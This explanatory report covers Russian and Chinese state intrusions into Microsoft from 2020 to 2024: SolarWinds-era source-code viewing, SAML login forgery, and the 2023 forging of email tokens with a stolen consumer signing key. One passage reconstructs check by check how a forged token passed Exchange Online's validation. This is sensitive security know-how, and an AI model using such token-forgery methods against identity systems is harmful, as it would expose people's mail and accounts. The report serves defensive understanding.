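# Nation-state intrusions into Microsoft's source code, identity systems and cloud, 2020–2024

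## What are tokens, signing keys and tenants, and who attacked them?

Between 2020 and 2024, Russian and Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft at least four times. They read and copied source code, forged the credentials that let people into cloud email, and took correspondence from Microsoft's executives and senior US officials. Spies target Microsoft both for its own secrets and for its customers' secrets. Governments and companies that once ran their own mail servers now rent Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and Microsoft also runs the system that decides who may log in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry members, warned in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can quickly be in a position to compromise that provider's customers.

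The hackers mostly logged in with credentials they had guessed, stolen or created, rather than breaking encryption.

### One login to cloud email

Suppose an employee of a foreign ministry opens Outlook in a web browser. The mail service sends the browser to a separate identity system, which for organisations is Entra ID (Azure Active Directory until 2023). The employee types a password and supplies a second factor, perhaps by approving a prompt on a phone. If both are correct, the identity system issues an access token, a short digitally signed statement of who the user is and what they may do. The browser passes the token to the mail service, which never receives the password. Engineers call the token a bearer token because the service admits anyone who presents it.

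A token in the standard format has three parts separated by full stops, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. The header identifies the signing algorithm and the key. The body is a list of "claims", including the issuer, the user, the user's organisation, the service the token is for, and when it expires. The third part is the signature.

The identity system keeps a private signing key secret and publishes the matching public key, which lets any service check signatures but not make them. In RS256, a common signing algorithm, the identity system hashes the token's header and body to a fixed-length number h. Ignoring some padding, it then computes the signature s = h^d mod n, where d is the secret. The mail service uses the published numbers n and e to confirm that s^e mod n equals h. The security of the scheme depends on how hard it is to work out d from n and e.

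The mail service checks the signature first. If the employee replaces their own name in the token with the minister's, h changes, the signature no longer matches it, and the service refuses the request.

Besides checking the signature, the service compares the issuer named in the token with the issuer it expects, and confirms that the signing key belongs to that issuer. Anyone can set up an organisation in Microsoft's cloud and obtain genuine tokens for its users, so without these checks someone could use a token from one organisation to open mail in another.

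A token also specifies its intended service, which the documentation calls the audience. For example, a travel-booking application might receive a token each time the employee logs in. If the mail service accepted tokens meant for other services, a dishonest travel company could use that token to read the employee's email. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

The last item is the expiry date. Entra ID gives most access tokens a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes (to spread out traffic, not for security), so someone who copies a token from a laptop has a limited time to use it. To spare users from logging in every hour, the identity system usually also issues a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. The browser exchanges it for a new access token if the user still has permission.

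Microsoft wrote these rules for outside developers, and its own services depart from them in places. Exchange Online, for example, normally derives its own further credentials from the Entra token. But both the rules and Microsoft's services depend on only the identity system holding the private key.

The checks protect no one once a thief has the signing key. The thief can write a token in the minister's name, fill in the right issuer and service, choose an expiry date and sign it, and every check will succeed. Changing the minister's password or adding a better second factor doesn't help, because the thief has skipped the stage of the login that uses them. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) calls this token forgery. The Cyber Safety Review Board described signing keys as "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels". It also reported that,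 during the response to the 2023 intrusion, engineers at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tried to re-create what the hackers had done. They managed to imitate the extraction of email but not the forged token, because they did not have the key.

A stolen token gives access to one person's account at one service, usually for about an hour, while a stolen key gives access to every account in its domain until someone removes it from the list of keys that services trust. This is one reason for identity systems to replace their keys regularly, which is called rotation. Entra ID rotates its keys periodically, and Microsoft suggests that services check for new public keys about every 24 hours.

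### Tenants and the two identity systems

Microsoft's customers share its cloud but are separated into tenants. A tenant is one organisation's separate area, with its own users, applications and permissions. Every token for a tenant's users includes the tenant's identification number, because the same user identifier can belong to unrelated people in different tenants. An organisation can have several tenants, and Microsoft has some for daily business and others for testing.

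Personal accounts, such as those used for Hotmail, Skype or Xbox, belong to an older, separate identity system called the Microsoft account (MSA) system. The separation is largely historical. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft designed the consumer system more than 20 years ago and introduced the one for organisations later. Each system has its own signing keys, managed separately. This should also protect organisations, because a key from the consumer system should not give access to a ministry's email. Microsoft automated key rotation for organisations and meant to do the same for consumers, but had not done so by the time of the 2023 intrusion.

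Microsoft also weakened the barrier between its work and personal account systems for convenience. Many applications accept both kinds of account, and customers asked for one place to look up both systems' public keys, so Microsoft provided a common list. Any service that uses such a list must itself check which system a key comes from. Microsoft's current documentation tells developers how to do this. All personal accounts count as a single tenant with a fixed number, and the list shows each key's issuer. A service should accept a consumer key only if the token names the consumer tenant exactly. In 2023 Exchange Online failed to make this check, and attackers used a consumer key to open government mailboxes.

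### Applications that log in by themselves

Programs log in too. A video-conferencing program may need to read calendars, for example, and a sales database may need to file customers' emails. Organisations allow this by registering OAuth applications in their tenants. OAuth is the open standard that programs use to obtain tokens. Some of these applications act only for a user who has logged in. Others present their own secret, such as a password or certificate, and receive a token with no user involved.

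An application of the second sort can have very broad access. For example, the Exchange Online permission full_access_as_app lets a program into mailboxes across the organisation. No person is present to approve a prompt on a phone, so an outsider often needs only the application's secret to reach all that mail. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) advised customers to look for applications that have more access than they need or that nobody uses any more. It also explained that applications appeal to spies because they can preserve access. An intruder who has broken into one user's account can create an application or grant new permissions to an existing one, and the application will keep working after the intruder loses access to the user's account.

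The number of these non-human identities is growing. In its latest annual report on digital threats, Microsoft (2026) counts both applications and AI agents among them.

### Why spies want source code

A source repository is where engineers keep a program's code, usually with a record of every past change and often with the scripts and settings needed to build and run it. Intruders can search it for flaws. For example, they might find that the code that validates tokens omits one of the checks described above. This takes skill and patience, and there may be no flaws to find.

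Secrets are quicker to exploit because they work at once. Engineers sometimes paste a password or key into a file to get a program running and forget to remove it, or remove it but leave a copy in the record of changes. Searching for these secrets is also easy to automate. In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using an AI-driven hacking framework called ARTEX to search GitHub, the largest public host of source code, for the secrets of OAuth applications. AI agents then used the applications to take further actions inside the victims' tenants.

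Source code can also help attackers find keys. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the Chinese hackers who broke into its systems in 2009 wanted to know where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it, and where companies keep the keys used for their login cookies. This suggests that the hackers wanted the code largely to help them get the keys.

In March 2024, Microsoft (2024) reported that Russian hackers were trying to use secrets they had found in its stolen email, including secrets that customers had emailed to the company. The hackers had also used information from that email to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories.

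### The two groups

Microsoft calls those Russian hackers Midnight Blizzard, and formerly called them Nobelium. Other security companies call them APT29, UNC2452 or Cozy Bear. The group collects intelligence, mainly from governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT companies in the United States and Europe. Microsoft traces its activity to early 2018.

On 15 April 2021, the US formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers tampered with widely used network-management software. The White House announced this in a fact sheet, *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), which said the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the judgement. That January, the previous administration had called the campaign only "likely of Russian origin", according to the White House's *Background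 Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). Britain also blamed the SVR, in the UK government's *UK and US expose global campaign of malign activity*.

These statements concern SolarWinds. Microsoft itself identified the group behind the later break-in, which it detected on 12 January 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). Its investigators recognised the group from email logs and from long experience of its habits. This is decent evidence, since Microsoft has the best access to the logs, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

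Microsoft first called the Chinese group Storm-0558. In its naming scheme, "Storm" is a provisional label for groups still under study, while "Typhoon" stands for China and "Blizzard" for Russia. Microsoft renamed the group in August 2024 and now lists it as Antique Typhoon. The main documents on the 2023 intrusion predate the change and use the name Storm-0558.

The public evidence here is more mixed. In July 2023 Microsoft was highly confident that the hackers were a distinct group, but had only "moderate confidence" that the group was based in China. It pointed to their working hours, eight to five, Monday to Friday, China time. On their own, these hours prove little, since Singapore and Perth keep the same time and hackers can choose when they work. The choice of victims is more suggestive. The group targeted US and European diplomatic and legislative bodies, and people connected with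 Taiwan or with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China.

The Cyber Safety Review Board went further in 2024 and described the group as affiliated with the Chinese state. It dated the group's activity to about 2000. It also reported that Google's threat analysts had linked at least one "entity" connected with Storm-0558 to the 2009 attack on Google and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, a company whose login codes tens of millions of people used. If Google is right, these hackers had been trying to steal the keys to other people's login systems for more than a decade before they were found with one of Microsoft's. Many of the Board's footnotes on the group read only "Anonymized", so readers cannot check how independent its sources are of one another. But the finding of state involvement does not rest on Microsoft alone, since the FBI and CISA also judged the 2023 campaign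 to be consistent with a sophisticated state group.

| Date | Actor | Way in | What the hackers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Midnight Blizzard | The SolarWinds campaign | Microsoft source code |
| April–August 2021 | Storm-0558 | An engineer's compromised device, from a company Microsoft had bought, and a captured token | Microsoft's corporate network, including documents on identity systems and Azure management |
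| May–June 2023 | Storm-0558 | Tokens forged with a stolen consumer signing key | Mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts |
| From November 2023 into 2024 | Midnight Blizzard | A password spray against a test account, then an OAuth application | Microsoft corporate email, some source repositories and internal systems |

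## What did the SolarWinds attackers take from Microsoft's source code?

The first of the intrusions into Microsoft was discovered because of a break-in at another company, SolarWinds. SolarWinds, based in Texas, sells Orion, which IT departments use to monitor the servers and other equipment on their networks. Many US federal agencies and large companies used it. Such software needs wide access to a network, so a hacker who controls it starts out with wide access too.

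Software companies use an automated process called a build to turn source code into a finished program. The hackers tampered with SolarWinds' build process and left the source code alone, Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021). An engineer reviewing Orion's source code would therefore have found nothing wrong. In October 2019 the hackers made a trial run, adding harmless code to see whether it reached the finished product. From March 2020 they used Orion updates to deliver a backdoor, a hidden program that let them control the machine running Orion.

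The attackers had plenty of time to prepare. SolarWinds first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). Its chief executive later put the start as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

SolarWinds told the US financial regulator that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a backdoored version, Krebs on Security (2020) reported. Installing it only gave the hackers an opening, which they used selectively, so the 18,000 often quoted as the number of victims overstates how many customers were hacked through it. SolarWinds later estimated that the hackers had compromised fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. This estimate leaves out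 anyone they reached by other means, and Senator Mark Warner told the hearing that investigators had found victims who did not use SolarWinds' products.

FireEye, one of the companies the attackers chose, noticed something odd in its network in November 2020 and put almost 100 people on the investigation. Mandia said the investigators exhausted every lead except the earliest trace of the intruders, which was on an Orion server. They took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor in December.

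SolarWinds confirmed the tampering on 13 December. Microsoft was an Orion customer and had been searching its own network for signs of the hackers. On 17 December Reuters reported that the hackers had got into Microsoft and used its products to attack others. According to GeekWire, Microsoft confirmed that it had found and removed the malicious SolarWinds files, but said it had no evidence that anyone had used its products to attack others.

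### What Microsoft found

Two weeks later, on 31 December, Microsoft (2020) disclosed that, besides planting a backdoor, the hackers had viewed source code in several repositories. They had used one of a small number of internal accounts in which investigators noticed unusual activity. The account did not have permission to change any code, and the investigators confirmed that nobody had changed any. This was the most important part of the announcement, because if the hackers had been able to alter Microsoft's products as they had altered Orion, they could have sent a backdoor to far more organisations than SolarWinds could reach.

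According to Microsoft's final findings, published on 18 February 2021, the hackers first viewed a file in a source repository in late November 2020 and lost access when Microsoft secured the accounts they were using in December. They kept trying to get back in until early January, about three weeks after the campaign became public. Backdoored versions of Orion had been available since March, and Microsoft did not explain what, if anything, the hackers had done in its network before November.

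The attackers did not reach most of Microsoft's source code, or all the repositories for any one product. In nearly all the repositories they entered, they ran a search and opened a few of the files it returned. Microsoft said the search terms showed they were looking for secrets.

In a small number of repositories they went further, and in some cases downloaded code. In December Microsoft had mentioned only viewing. These repositories held code for parts of three products:

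- Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including some service, security and identity components
- Intune, which organisations use to manage employees' laptops and phones
- Exchange, the email system

Microsoft described each of these as a "small subset" but has not said which files the hackers took. Even a small subset of the identity code could include the part that decides whether to accept a login. Microsoft also did not list the search terms or explain how the hackers had taken over the accounts.

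The attackers' search for secrets seems to have failed. Microsoft forbids engineers to put secrets in code, and when it checked current and past versions of the repositories after the intrusion, it found no "live, production credentials". This is reassuring about the most immediate danger, but the wording does not rule out expired credentials or credentials for test systems. Test systems can matter, since the same group's break-in at Microsoft in November 2023 began with a test account.

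### Forged login statements

While reading Microsoft's code, the hackers also read its customers' email, often with forged credentials. Forging the credentials depended on an arrangement called federation.

Many organisations that had moved their email to Microsoft's cloud still ran their own login servers. Such an organisation, called federated, configures Microsoft's Entra ID to trust its server. When an employee logs in, the server issues a signed statement of who they are, in a format called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language). Entra ID only checks the signature before issuing its own token for the mail service. *Understanding "Solorigate"'s Identity IOCs* (Weinert, 2020), a post for Microsoft's identity blog, compared the login server to a theatre's box office, the statement to a ticket and the signature to the hologram on it.

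The hackers usually began by gaining control of the customer's network, for example through Orion. They then stole the private key that the login server used to sign its statements. With the key, they could write and sign a statement in the name of one of the customer's cloud administrators and log in as that person. As the administrator, they added a password or certificate of their own to an OAuth application that already had permission to read mail. They could then log in as the application and collect the email of the people they were interested in. They preferred applications that handled a lot of traffic, such as mail archives, where a little extra traffic would attract no attention, and they picked different applications at different customers.

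Instead of stealing the customer's key, the attackers sometimes used a compromised cloud administrator's account to configure Entra ID to trust a second login server, which they controlled. Microsoft (2020) listed this as another way to achieve the same result. The attackers gave their servers names that resembled those of the real ones, in one example replacing the digit 0 with the letter O. Weinert suggested that they may have added a server when they could not extract the key, possibly because the customer kept it in a hardware security module.

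A service that receives a forged login token is unlikely to notice, because the signature is genuine. Microsoft caught some of the forgeries because the hackers were careless with other details. Some tokens were valid for exactly 40 hours, which is unusually long. Others had an issue time later than their arrival time, or recorded a second login factor although the customer did not require one for logins from the office. Microsoft generally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days and never recorded whole tokens, so there were probably forgeries it could not detect.

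Weinert did not name the attackers at the time. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking methods, now attributes the forgeries to APT29, another name for Midnight Blizzard.

The US National Security Agency did not consider the method a flaw in the design of SAML. Its *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) explained that federation depends on trust in the customer's own servers, and that whoever controls those servers can abuse that trust. This is correct about the protocol, but a whistleblower later told ProPublica that Microsoft had long known of a related weakness in its own product and had refused to address it. Researchers at the security company CyberArk first described the method in 2017, and it is still in use. Mathew's *The 'Ghost' in the Database* (July 2026) called it one of the most effective ways to forge identities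 in Microsoft's systems.

A key stolen from a customer's login server exposes that customer and the services that trust it. To forge logins for every customer, the hackers would have needed a key belonging to Microsoft, and there is no sign that they got one in 2020. In December Microsoft said it had found no evidence of forged SAML statements being used against its own corporate domains. In February it went further, saying the hackers had been unable to use the technique there or to obtain privileged credentials.

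The stronger statement may well be right, but neither Microsoft nor any public government review has published evidence that would let outsiders check it. The White House told the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin its work with SolarWinds, but ProPublica found that the Board never reviewed the case, because the Department of Homeland Security decided that others had already studied it closely. The GAO examined the effects on federal agencies and did not engage with Microsoft. A 2021 National Security Council review remains secret.

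### Does it matter if spies read the code?

In its December post, Microsoft wrote that "viewing source code isn't tied to elevation of risk". It gave two reasons. Its employees can read much of other teams' code, a practice it calls "inner source", so it does not rely on secrecy to keep its products secure. Its engineers also assume that attackers know the code when they consider how someone might attack a product.

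This is sound engineering practice. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The formulas for the signature scheme that protects Microsoft's tokens are in textbooks, but a forger still needs the secret key. Linux, whose source code anyone can read, runs a large part of the internet.

Microsoft has also shown much of its code to governments. Under a programme that began in 2003, officials can read and search the code of Windows, Office, SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server, and Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* lists looking for vulnerabilities as one use. In 2010, following an earlier agreement in 2002, Microsoft agreed to let Russian state bodies study the code of Windows 7, Office 2010 and other products. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Opens Windows for FSB* reported that these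 bodies included the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. If Microsoft was willing to show Windows to Russian intelligence to sell more software to the Russian state, it presumably didn't think that reading the code was enough to break it.

But the comparison with what the hackers took in 2020 is loose. The programme's list includes Exchange, but not Azure's identity components or Intune. Officials read the code through Microsoft's website, where the company can identify them, while a thief can study a downloaded copy in private for years. The SVR is also a different agency from the FSB.

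The main weakness of Microsoft's argument is that assuming an attacker knows the code does not remove the mistakes in it. All large programs have flaws that their makers have not found, and Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that reading code is the fastest way to find its weaknesses. A small test of this came in February 2004, when part of the code of Windows NT and Windows 2000 leaked onto the internet on a Thursday. By the following Monday, an anonymous programmer had read some of it and published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5 that let outsiders run their own code on a victim's computer, according to eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web* (2004). Microsoft replied that it already knew about the flaw and had fixed it in a newer version, but everyone still using the old version was now exposed to a flaw that the leak had made public.

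Cloud software differs from Internet Explorer in two ways that affect how useful stolen source code is. Microsoft runs the cloud service itself, so it can repair a flaw for all customers at once, which makes the stolen code less useful. But outsiders never get a copy of the programs that run only in Microsoft's data centres, whereas anyone can buy a copy of Windows and take it apart. Spies interested in such a program can send it requests and study the replies, but they have few other ways to learn how it works, so its source code is more useful to them than the code of Windows.

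Login code is especially useful to attackers because it shows which checks a service makes on a token, in what order, and what happens when a field is missing or has an unexpected value. A forgotten check can be obvious in the code but very hard to detect from outside. In 2023, for example, Exchange Online failed to check which identity system a signing key belonged to, and an attacker would have needed a consumer signing key to test for that mistake from outside. The hackers who exploited it were Chinese, and nobody has shown that they learned of it from stolen code. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the group behind the 2009 attack on Google was known for breaking into cloud identity systems, stealing source code and forging tokens.

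The US government also treats stolen source code as a danger. In October 2025, CISA issued an emergency directive after state-linked hackers stole part of the source code of F5, which makes equipment for managing network traffic. CISA warned that the code could give the hackers a "technical advantage" and help them find unknown flaws, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). F5's position was worse than Microsoft's because the hackers also took information about vulnerabilities and because F5's customers have to update their own devices.

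Microsoft argued the other side in 2002, when several US states wanted a court to make it share technical information with competitors. Its executive Jim Allchin testified that disclosure could damage national security. He admitted that one Microsoft protocol contained a coding mistake too dangerous to reveal (Carlson, 2002, *Allchin*). Microsoft's practices may have improved greatly in the 18 years between that testimony and the SolarWinds intrusion. But Microsoft had an interest in making both statements, since it wanted to keep information from its rivals in 2002 and to reassure its customers in 2020.

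Microsoft's claim seems too strong. Probably no product became insecure simply because the hackers had read its code, but reading it gave them a better chance of finding flaws before Microsoft did. The size of that advantage depends on which files they took. Microsoft seems to have seen some risk itself, since it went back through the repositories to make sure they contained no working secrets.

### Have hackers used the code since?

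No public evidence ties the code stolen in 2020 to any later attack. The most suspicious coincidence involves Microsoft's email system, Exchange, one of the products whose code the SolarWinds hackers had reached. In March 2021 Microsoft reported that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange Server, the version that customers run on their own machines. The White House blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, according to the GAO, and nothing public suggests that they had the code the Russian hackers stole.

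No one outside the attackers' circle knows how the signing key used in the 2023 email intrusion was stolen. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses without establishing how or when the theft happened, so the idea that the SolarWinds intrusion led to it is still conjecture.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an attack looks the same whether hackers found the flaw by reading stolen code or in some other way. Warner said at the 2021 hearing that the footholds gained in the campaign, including those at large IT suppliers, might provide openings for years.

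### The support agent's computer

The group got back into Microsoft within months, though on a much smaller scale. In June 2021 Microsoft announced that it had found information-stealing malware on the computer of a customer-support agent who could see basic account information for a small number of customers. The hackers used some of this information to launch what Microsoft's *New Nobelium activity* (2021) called "highly-targeted attacks" on them. Accurate account details, even basic ones, make a fake message more likely to seem genuine. Microsoft removed the hackers' access, secured the computer and informed the customers. It also said that it gives support agents as few permissions as possible, which probably limited the damage.

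The hackers gained this access in the second half of May, according to *New NOBELIUM Activity Compromises Microsoft Support Agent* (2021), a bulletin from H-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security warnings. H-ISAC also wrote that the breach had led to the compromise of three organisations. Microsoft's own post does not support this. It described three compromised organisations as victims of the hackers' wider campaign and did not trace them to the agent's computer.

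The hackers in that campaign mostly guessed passwords, partly by password spraying, and mostly failed. They targeted organisations in 36 countries. About 45% of the activity focused on US interests. IT companies made up 57% of the targets, and government made up 20%. IT suppliers often have access to their customers' systems, so the group was apparently still looking for a supplier it could use to reach other organisations, as it had used SolarWinds.

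## How did a stolen key open government mailboxes in 2023?

The SolarWinds hackers could forge logins only for customers whose own login systems they had taken over. In May and June 2023, the Chinese group Storm-0558 instead forged logins with one of Microsoft's own signing keys. The group read the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others. The key came from Microsoft's consumer identity system, so it should not have opened any government mailbox. It was seven years old, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in 2021. Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key, but how it used the key is fairly clear.

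### Why the key still worked

After the intrusion, Microsoft published the stolen key's thumbprint, a short code computed from the key's public certificate. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* identified the key by comparing old copies of Microsoft's public key lists, saved by the Internet Archive. A key listed since at least 2016 had disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023, and its certificate had the same thumbprint. The certificate had expired on 4 April 2021, but the key had stayed on the lists for two more years.

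Microsoft described the key as inactive, apparently meaning that its identity system no longer signed tokens with it. But retiring a key also requires removing its public half from the lists that services use to verify tokens. Until Microsoft did that, services kept accepting tokens signed with the private half.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed this when work to secure the consumer key systems ran into unexpected difficulties. Staff replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand. They stopped replacing them in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about aging keys.

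Removing a key is risky because services stop trusting every token signed with it. *Notification* (Turscak, 2021), a post by a Microsoft employee on the company's support site, describes an outage of this kind on 15 March 2021. An automated system removed a key that should have stayed, and people could no longer log in to many services that relied on Microsoft's identity system. Engineers restored the list of keys after about two hours, but some services had stored the faulty version, and the last of them recovered only the next morning.

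The Board does not say which outage led Microsoft to stop rotating its consumer keys. The March outage fits the date, but it was caused by the automated rotation of organisations' keys, which does not match the cause the Board gives, so the Board may have meant a different outage.

Microsoft's pause in key rotation lasted about two years, though a few weeks would have been a sensible response to the outage. Microsoft had no alerts about old keys that would have forced it to reconsider. The Board said that stopping rotation completely without making the automated replacement a priority was a troubling example of how Microsoft weighed security risks.

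### Why work email accepted a consumer key

The old key alone would have given the hackers access only to personal accounts, but a mistake Microsoft made in 2022 let them into government mail.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the mistake to September 2018, when the company introduced a common list of both systems' public keys. Microsoft updated its documentation to explain which keys were valid for which accounts, but it did not update the software libraries that developers use to check tokens. The libraries checked that a signature was mathematically correct, but not that the key belonged to the right identity system.

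When Microsoft moved its mail systems to the common list in 2022, the mail developers assumed that the libraries performed all the necessary checks, so they did not add the missing one. From then on, Exchange Online would accept a token for a government employee even if it was signed with a consumer key. Microsoft later corrected its published account of the key's theft, but it has not changed this part of its explanation.

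The mistake was easy to make because the check is not part of OpenID Connect, the general standard for these logins. Wiz pointed out that Microsoft had added the check as its own extension and left each application's owner to implement it. The Board put more of the blame on the libraries, which Microsoft's partners also used. It also found that Microsoft's services used various libraries to check tokens, which made it harder to apply the same rules everywhere and complicated the repair.

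If Microsoft had removed it in March 2021 as planned, the key would have been gone before Exchange Online started using the common list.

Microsoft does not know when the hackers discovered that the stolen consumer key also gave access to organisations' mail. It suspects they found out by trial and error, because they were studying its technology and bypassing its security measures in test tenants.

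### A forged token, check by check

Microsoft's documentation and its descriptions of the intrusion are enough to reconstruct roughly how the hackers would have gained access to a State Department official's email. Microsoft has not published any of the forged tokens, however, and its mail service may have made its checks in a different order from the reconstruction.

The hackers first identify the 2016 key as the signing key in the token's header. In the body, they name the official as the user, the State Department's tenant as the issuer, and Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Outlook, as the intended service. They need the tenant's identification number, which anyone can look up from an organisation's web domain. Finally, they choose an expiry date, hash the header and body, and sign the result with the private key.

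The hackers can forge the token on their own computer with the stolen key. Microsoft's identity system has no record of the token because it never issued it. The hackers then present the token to Outlook Web Access.

| Check | The forged token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signing key on the published list? | The 2016 key was still on the common list | Passed, because Microsoft had not retired the key |
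| Does the signature match the contents? | The hackers signed with the real private key | Passed |
| Does the issuer match the user's tenant? | Both fields gave the State Department's tenant | Passed |
| Does the signing key belong to that issuer? | No, it belonged to the consumer system | **Should have failed, but Exchange Online did not check** |
| Is the token meant for this service? | The hackers had named Outlook Web Access | Passed |
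| Is the token still valid? | The hackers had chosen the expiry date | Passed |

The mail service could have caught the forgery by comparing two numbers it already had. The common list gave the consumer tenant's number as the issuer of the 2016 key, while the token gave the State Department's number.

Once inside, the hackers exploited another flaw, this one in an Outlook Web Access function that issues tokens for Exchange Online. Microsoft reported that they used their forged token to obtain a genuine one from this function. The function would then accept a token it had issued earlier as grounds for issuing a new one, so the hackers could keep renewing their access. They used scripts to find conversations and download messages and attachments. They sent their requests through proxy servers, some near the victims, probably to make the traffic look ordinary.

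Microsoft's failure to retire the key did wider damage than the missing check. If Exchange Online had made the check, the hackers could not have read any organisation's mail, but they could still have read personal mail because they had a real consumer key. If Microsoft had retired the key, they could not have read either kind.

### Whose email the hackers read

Microsoft at first estimated that the hackers had reached about 25 organisations. The Board counted 22, plus 503 personal accounts of people who probably had links to those organisations. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the US, and some belonged to former government officials. The victims outside the US included four foreign government bodies, four educational institutions and three private-sector organisations. Microsoft warned 63 prominent people in the UK that the hackers had targeted them or broken into their accounts.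 The Board did not learn why the hackers had picked the British victims.

The Board named four American officials whose mail the hackers had read:

- Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary
- R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China
- Daniel Kritenbrink, the assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific affairs
- Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee and a member of the House Taiwan Caucus

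The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, said the emails were unclassified and the hackers had not got into classified systems (IT Brew, *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says*, 2024). But unclassified email can still be valuable to a foreign government. A Senate staffer told CNN that the hackers had broken into the accounts of ten officials, nine of whom worked on East Asia and the Pacific, and had taken details of officials' travel plans (Lyngaas, *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials in May*).

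The Board later counted 13 compromised State Department accounts, and its chair and deputy chair called the stolen material "the espionage equivalent of gold". Some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June, so China may have learned in advance what the Americans hoped to get from the talks.

The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the first break-in to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have been earlier. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer on 16 June. Its standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days, so it could not see much further back than mid-May. Microsoft also traced five of the group's proxy servers back to March and April, the earliest to 9 March. This is weak evidence of an earlier start, since the hackers could have used the servers for something else.

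The end date is also slightly unclear. The Board wrote that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but also that Microsoft did not discover the key's misuse until 26 June. In Microsoft's own chronology, which makes more sense, the company stopped the hackers from renewing tokens on 26 June and stopped Outlook Web Access from accepting tokens signed with the stolen key on 27 June. It finished replacing the key on 29 June. On 3 July it blocked the tokens that the hackers had already made for personal accounts. This chronology also fits the dates Wiz found in the archived key lists.

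Almost as soon as the forgeries stopped working, the hackers tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. This suggests, but does not prove, that they had no other working key.

### What else could the key have opened?

With the key and the missing check, the hackers could have read essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. In July 2023, Microsoft and Wiz publicly disagreed about whether the danger extended beyond email.

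In its first announcement on 11 July, Microsoft (2023) said it had seen the hackers use forged tokens only on Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com, its consumer email service. Ten days later, Wiz argued that the key could have given access to much more. Microsoft publishes separate key lists for different kinds of application. Wiz found that the stolen key had been on the list for applications that accept only personal accounts, and on the common list for applications that accept both personal and work accounts. Any application that relied on either list would have trusted the key.

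A forger's options depended on the application. An outside company's website with a "login with Microsoft" button, for example, would have accepted a forged token for any customer who used a personal account. Even a careful developer could not have prevented this, because the key was valid for personal accounts. The hackers could also have impersonated customers with work accounts if the website's developers had made the same mistake as Microsoft's mail developers, which Wiz thought many developers had.

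The key did not work on applications that an organisation had restricted to its own tenant, because those relied on a different list. It also did not work on applications that used the older version of Microsoft's login protocol.

| Target | Could the key open it? | Did the hackers use it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations' mail in Exchange Online | Yes, essentially any mailbox | Yes, at 22 organisations |
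| Personal email accounts | Yes | Yes, 503 accounts |
| Personal accounts in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams | Yes | Microsoft saw no sign of it |
| Outside companies' applications that accept personal accounts | Yes, and work accounts too if the application did not check whose key it was | Unknown, because few kept the necessary logs |
| Applications restricted to one organisation | No | No |

Microsoft replied that Wiz's post described "hypothetical attack scenarios" and that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild", according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. A spokesperson told The Washington Post that many of Wiz's claims were "speculative and not evidence-based".

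This was odd, because Microsoft's own engineers had checked the analysis. Shir Tamari, who wrote it, said they had helped correct it and "eventually they approved everything", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted*. Microsoft declined to answer detailed questions about the engineers' role. Jake Williams, a security researcher and former US National Security Agency hacker, called the analysis "unimpeachable". Wiz sells cloud security, so it stood to gain from an alarming finding, but its argument rested on public key lists that anyone could inspect.

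Wiz had worked out what the key could do, and Microsoft mostly answered with what it had seen the hackers do. The Board's report supports Wiz's analysis, finding that the hackers could have used the key on other Microsoft cloud applications, and on outside companies' applications that trusted it by design or by mistake. CISA also found that Microsoft's public statements left out information about what else the key allowed. The Board reported that Microsoft was confident the hackers had used the key only on email, and the Board offered no evidence to the contrary.

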